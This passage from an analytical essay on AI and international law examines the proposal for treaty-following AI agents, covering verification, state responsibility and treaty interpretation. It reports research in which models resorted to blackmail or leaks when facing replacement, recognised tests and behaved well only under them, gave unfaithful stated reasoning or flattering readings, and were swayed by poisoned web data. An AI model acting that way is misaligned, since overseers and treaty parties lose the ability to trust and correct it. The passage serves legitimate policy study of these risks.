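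The clearest signs of erosion are in the military field. According to ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, the most powerful states openly sideline multilateral agreements on military AI. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) argues that contracts between governments and AI companies are displacing collective rules. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" and excluded it from defence procurement, a decision that was before the courts in April 2026. OpenAI then took on classified work under terms it had negotiated itself. These contracts can determine what a military system does in practice, and only a few governments and firms can negotiate them, which fits the role of differential enabler. But they don't release any state from the Geneva Conventions. "Displacing" is therefore too strong a word for what is happening to existing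 law, though it may be accurate for new limits that states might otherwise have negotiated together.

There is still no well-documented case of an AI tool preventing or causing a conflict between two treaties. The closest evidence comes from simpler software. In 2016 the legal scholars Wolfgang Alschner and Dmitriy Skougarevskiy used a computer to compare the wording of about two thousand investment agreements. A rich country's agreements tended to resemble one another because it negotiated from its own template. Poorer countries had signed a mixture of other governments' texts, so their obligations were much less consistent. A poor country could use such a comparison to find contradictions in its own treaties, but would need its richer partners' consent to remove them.

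## Treaty-following AI and the limits of automation

Maas has written about automating international law since 2019, but he recommends automating very little of it. In a half-joking answer in criticalmaas, he limited automation to the wholly uncontested parts of the law and excluded any rule that secrecy or false data would undermine. He referred readers to section 5.6 of his 2025 book for more detail.

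Taken seriously, the joke's conditions would rule out automating almost any area of international law. Allocating radio call signs to countries might meet them. Arms inspections would fail because of secrecy, and customary law would fail because its evidence is scattered and easy to contaminate. Yet in December 2025 Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed a kind of automation for areas the joke excludes, where states are secretive and distrustful. The two positions are compatible if the joke is about making and judging law, because the proposal mainly automates a state's compliance with rules it has already accepted.

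### How a treaty-following agent would work

*Treaty-Following AI* starts from a worry about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Governments may soon use large numbers of them for intelligence, logistics and military planning. An agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to the law, which the article calls a "henchman", might breach a treaty whenever this seemed useful, even without orders. Other governments could not tell whether the breach was ordered, and would probably assume that it was. A henchman also lacks the restraints on human officials, who sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and who fear prosecution. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

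Treaty-following AI adapts "law-following AI", a proposal by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and others for AI agents that refuse to break the law. Two or more states would negotiate a treaty limiting what their agents may do. Each state would then train or configure its agents to follow instructions unless doing so would breach the treaty. The article's examples include a ban on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure and a promise to share the economic benefits of AI, but it does not prescribe the limits.

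Suppose two states agree that their AI agents will not "interfere with" each other's power networks, and an intelligence officer tells an agent to find out which substations supply a naval base. Before acting, the agent would write out its reasoning about the treaty. Reading public planning documents raises no problem. Logging in to a substation's control system without changing anything might count as interference, so the agent lists the plausible meanings of "interfere with" and looks for rulings by any tribunal the treaty designates. It estimates a 30 per cent chance that logging in would breach the treaty. If the treaty allows at most a five per cent risk, the agent refuses to log in and offers to study satellite images instead.

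A full legal analysis of every action would be slow and expensive. Agents could save it for doubtful cases, or reuse the stored reasoning of other agents that have faced the same question. If a state's law-following agents are much slower than its rivals' lawless ones, the state has a strong reason to leave the treaty.

### Inspecting agents instead of orders

A state checking another's promise about AI agents would ordinarily want to see the instructions officials had given them. Those instructions contain nearly everything an intelligence service needs to keep secret. Treaty-following agents might ease this tradeoff between verification and secrecy, because the other state could check the agents without seeing their instructions. If both governments know that every agent on the other side refuses to interfere with power networks, neither needs to read the other's instructions.

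Inspectors could check that the model running in a data centre is identical to one both sides approved. Agents could also connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal judgments with those of a third party's agent. Companies have already used secure facilities to let foreign governments examine source code while protecting it from theft.

Some secrets would still leak. In the power-network example, the sampled judgment could reveal an interest in the naval base even though the agent had obeyed the treaty. Checking the model's identity reveals less, but it proves nothing about a different model in a hidden data centre or in the hands of a private contractor. *Treaty-Following AI* recognises both ways around the treaty, and that developers replace their models often, so someone would have to certify each new version. It also points out that large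 data centres are hard to hide. The proposal therefore looks most useful for activities that need a lot of computing power, and least useful where a few agents on rented servers could do the damage.

The need for inspection also depends on what the parties have promised. A country that was promised a share of AI's benefits would quickly notice if the deliveries stopped. A ban on using agents to automate AI research inside a government's own network is much harder to police, because a breach might go undetected for years.

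### Who answers for the agent

Only states would be parties to the treaty, and Maas and Olasunkanmi want them to remain responsible for what their AI agents do. Existing law does not clearly provide for this. The standard reference, a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, attributes to a state the conduct of its organs and of people acting on its instructions or under its control. The drafters had human beings in mind, and according to their commentary a state acts only where there is "some action or omission" by people.

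This gap could weaken the treaty, because a sophisticated agent might reason that the treaty binds only states, that its own conduct is not the state's, and that nothing therefore forbids the action it is considering. Making agents legal persons under international law would worsen the problem by separating them from the governments that use them. *Treaty-Following AI* instead favors treating the agent's conduct as the state's own. It argues that the commentary requires only "some" human action, and that deploying and instructing an agent would be enough. It also argues that a state has "effective control" of an agent because the state provides the computing power and can switch the agent off.

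The point about computing power is weaker than it looks. When the ICJ set out the effective-control test in 1986, it held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and equipped. Supplying an agent with computing power resembles supplying a rebel with weapons. The ability to switch the agent off is a better argument, since the United States could not stop a rebel mid-operation, but an off switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. States could avoid this debate by adopting another of the article's suggestions, a treaty clause making each party responsible for any AI system deployed under its jurisdiction or control.

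### Whether this is displacement

In 2021, Maas treated automated enforcement and architectural control as separate pathways, but treaty-following AI combines them. Compliance is built into the agent, as in architectural control, and the 2025 article calls the treaty an "infrastructural" constraint on the agent. But the constraint is still a legal text, which the parties can amend and the agent has to interpret, and which can contain exceptions for emergencies. The article also sets aside the use of AI to draft or negotiate treaties, so diplomats would still make the law.

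A treaty-following AI agent would take over the work of the ministry lawyer who tells officials whether a plan is legal. Officials could also no longer ignore the legal advice, at least while they use the agent. This is displacement by Maas's definition, but only the "soft" kind that leaves the rules in force.

States could go further by putting the limits in a non-binding political statement and configuring their agents to obey it as if it were law. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that this might be a new form of commitment, neither hard law nor soft law. A state that removed the limits from its agents would break a political promise but not a treaty. The technology would take the place of a legal obligation, and governments that struggle to get treaties through their parliaments might find this version the easiest to adopt.

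Strict obedience by AI agents may also change what states are willing to promise. More than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss law-following AI, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a concern that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Automation can also lead to rules being applied more aggressively than legislators ever expected. Treaties contain plenty of ambitious language that governments accepted because they expected some leeway in complying. If their AI agents will follow every word strictly, governments may insist on weaker language.

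### Knowing the law and obeying it

An AI agent that had to ask a human lawyer about every legal question would be much less useful, so law-following AI must be able to reason about law fairly reliably on its own. The evidence is encouraging. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in the spring of 2025. In 2025, researchers also anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, in which students argue an imaginary case before the ICJ. The scores ranged from average to superior, with a few close to perfect, although the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. Models have improved a good deal since then.

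These results measure skill at legal analysis, and they don't show whether an agent would refuse an illegal shortcut to finish a task. The evidence on obedience is much less comforting. *Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement, often despite direct commands not to. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of current methods for controlling AI behaviour as mixed. Users can still talk models out of their safeguards, and some models recognise when they are being tested. Such recognition is a particular problem for a treaty, because the parties would depend on tests to decide which agents to trust. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that the agents of 2025 were too unreliable for their scheme and designed it for more capable successors. Greater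 capability will probably fix the weaknesses in legal analysis, but it is less clear that it will fix disobedience, since an agent that is better at legal analysis is also better at finding excuses not to comply.

Some rules would be hard for an AI agent to follow even if following them were its only goal. The Cambridge workshop discussed autonomous weapons, which have to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. A weapon that applies the rules too loosely kills civilians, while one that applies them too strictly may not fire on a lawful target, endangering the soldiers who rely on it. An attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and nobody has a formula for that. A ban on entering listed power networks would be far easier to build into a machine.

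Workshop participants reached no general agreement on how to design law-following AI, but few disputed that the threat of liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human agents. This is a good reason to start with agents that states deploy, as the treaty proposal does.

### Three problems of interpretation

Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters must read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They must also consider how the parties have since applied it. The convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty, so Maas and Olasunkanmi see nothing to stop an AI agent from using these rules to govern its own conduct, although its readings would not bind anyone else.

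Evidence of how states have applied a treaty is scattered across official statements, news reports and websites, and a state could plant false or slanted material there. Deeks and Hollis, whom *Treaty-Following AI* quotes, warn that a model's account of the law may "turn more on the volume of that data than its origins". If officials notice that chatbots influence how people understand international law, they will have a reason to flood the internet with their preferred version. A pro-Russian network called Pravda has already done something similar in politics, publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time.

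Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that false evidence misleads human lawyers too, and that states could restrict their agents to authenticated records. This seems enough for a treaty between two governments, provided they can agree on which records to include. Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest that the agents' own decisions, perhaps hundreds of thousands per agent each year, could count as state practice and far outnumber the fakes. This is riskier, because if the agents share a mistake, their record will repeat it hundreds of thousands of times, and later agents will treat it as what the parties meant. It would also require governments to accept that a machine's decision can express their legal opinion, which Maas and Olasunkanmi admit is contentious.

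Even with clean evidence, an agent might favour its own state. It might interpret a treaty as a government's lawyer often does, looking for a defensible and convenient reading rather than the best one, which a neutral judge would seek. The article suggests that states are unlikely to deploy agents that disregard their interests, and that the parties might tolerate small differences for the sake of cooperation. Models also tend to give answers that please their users, so an agent might drift towards convenient readings without being instructed to.

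Small departures from what a treaty's drafters intended are tolerable when they are roughly equal on both sides. In the power-network treaty, both states' agents might decide that looking around a control system is not interference. The treaty would then be looser than intended, but equally so for both states. If one state has a much better model, its agents will find more defensible exceptions, and the treaty will slowly come to favour that state. Reading the agents' written reasoning may not reveal this bias, because a model's stated reasons often differ from what produced its answer. The article's practical alternative is for the parties to test the agents on many cases until both accept the results. Testing would catch a consistent bias, but not an agent that behaves well only during tests.

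The remaining problem comes from systemic integration. If an agent must read its treaty in light of other rules binding the parties, a single ambiguous word could require it to consult trade law, human rights law and the law of the sea. It might use much computing power and still find that the regimes disagree. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest three responses. States could require less thoroughness for minor decisions, or draft the treaty to address likely overlaps in advance. The agent could also consult one outside regime at a time, chosen at random or for a reason, and stop as soon as it finds guidance.

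The drafting reply is the most convincing, though it depends on negotiators foreseeing the overlaps and agreeing on how to handle them. An agent that stopped at the first useful regime would save time, but results would be less consistent. If one agent looked first at trade law and another at human rights law, and each found an answer, they could apply the same clause in opposite ways. A fixed order of search would prevent this, but choosing the order means deciding which regime matters most, which states have avoided doing for decades.

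### A treaty with its own rules

States can avoid many of these difficulties by writing their own rules of interpretation, since the Vienna Convention's rules are only defaults and Article 31(4) lets the parties give a term a special meaning. A treaty on AI agents could define "self-replication", which has no settled meaning in international law. Because agents can read very long documents, the treaty could also set separate duties for individual military bases or undersea cables. It could direct agents to follow the practice of other treaty-following agents when the text is unclear, and create a tribunal of human judges to rule on hypothetical cases before they arise.

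All this would make agents more predictable. A tribunal would also leave the hardest questions to people, although states may rebel against judges who stray too far from the states' intentions. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body gained more influence over the meaning of trade agreements than its founders had planned, and it stopped working in 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

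The same features could separate the treaty from the rest of international law. An agent that takes its definitions from the treaty, its examples from the conduct of similar agents and its answers from the treaty's own tribunal would have little reason to consult other international law. In the MOX Plant case, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that the same words can come to mean different things in different treaties. Treaty-following AI would create such differences by design, and thousands of agents would act on the treaty's special meanings every day. The scheme could then accelerate fragmentation in Maas's sense, even if every agent obeyed its treaty perfectly.

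Maas and Olasunkanmi do not draw this conclusion, which is an inference from their design. In *Treaty-Following AI*, they give a narrower warning that outside states may see self-contained AI treaties as a way for the parties to contract out of existing obligations, because states have deliberately created treaty conflicts before. As a possible safeguard, they mention provisions that keep the treaty's interpretation coherent with other international norms. Such provisions would reduce the separation, but the agents would again have to consult the outside rules that the special definitions were meant to let them avoid.

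The choice of which treaty to build into an agent could also cause separation. A treaty-following agent refuses only what its designated treaty forbids. The agent that would not enter a substation might still break into a hospital's records to find out when the naval base's officers were away, because its treaty covered only power networks. The state would still be bound by its human rights obligations, but compliance with them would depend on officials and courts, whereas the agent itself would follow the power-network treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave agents that follow all of international law to future work, and argue that it makes sense to first find out whether an agent can follow one treaty.
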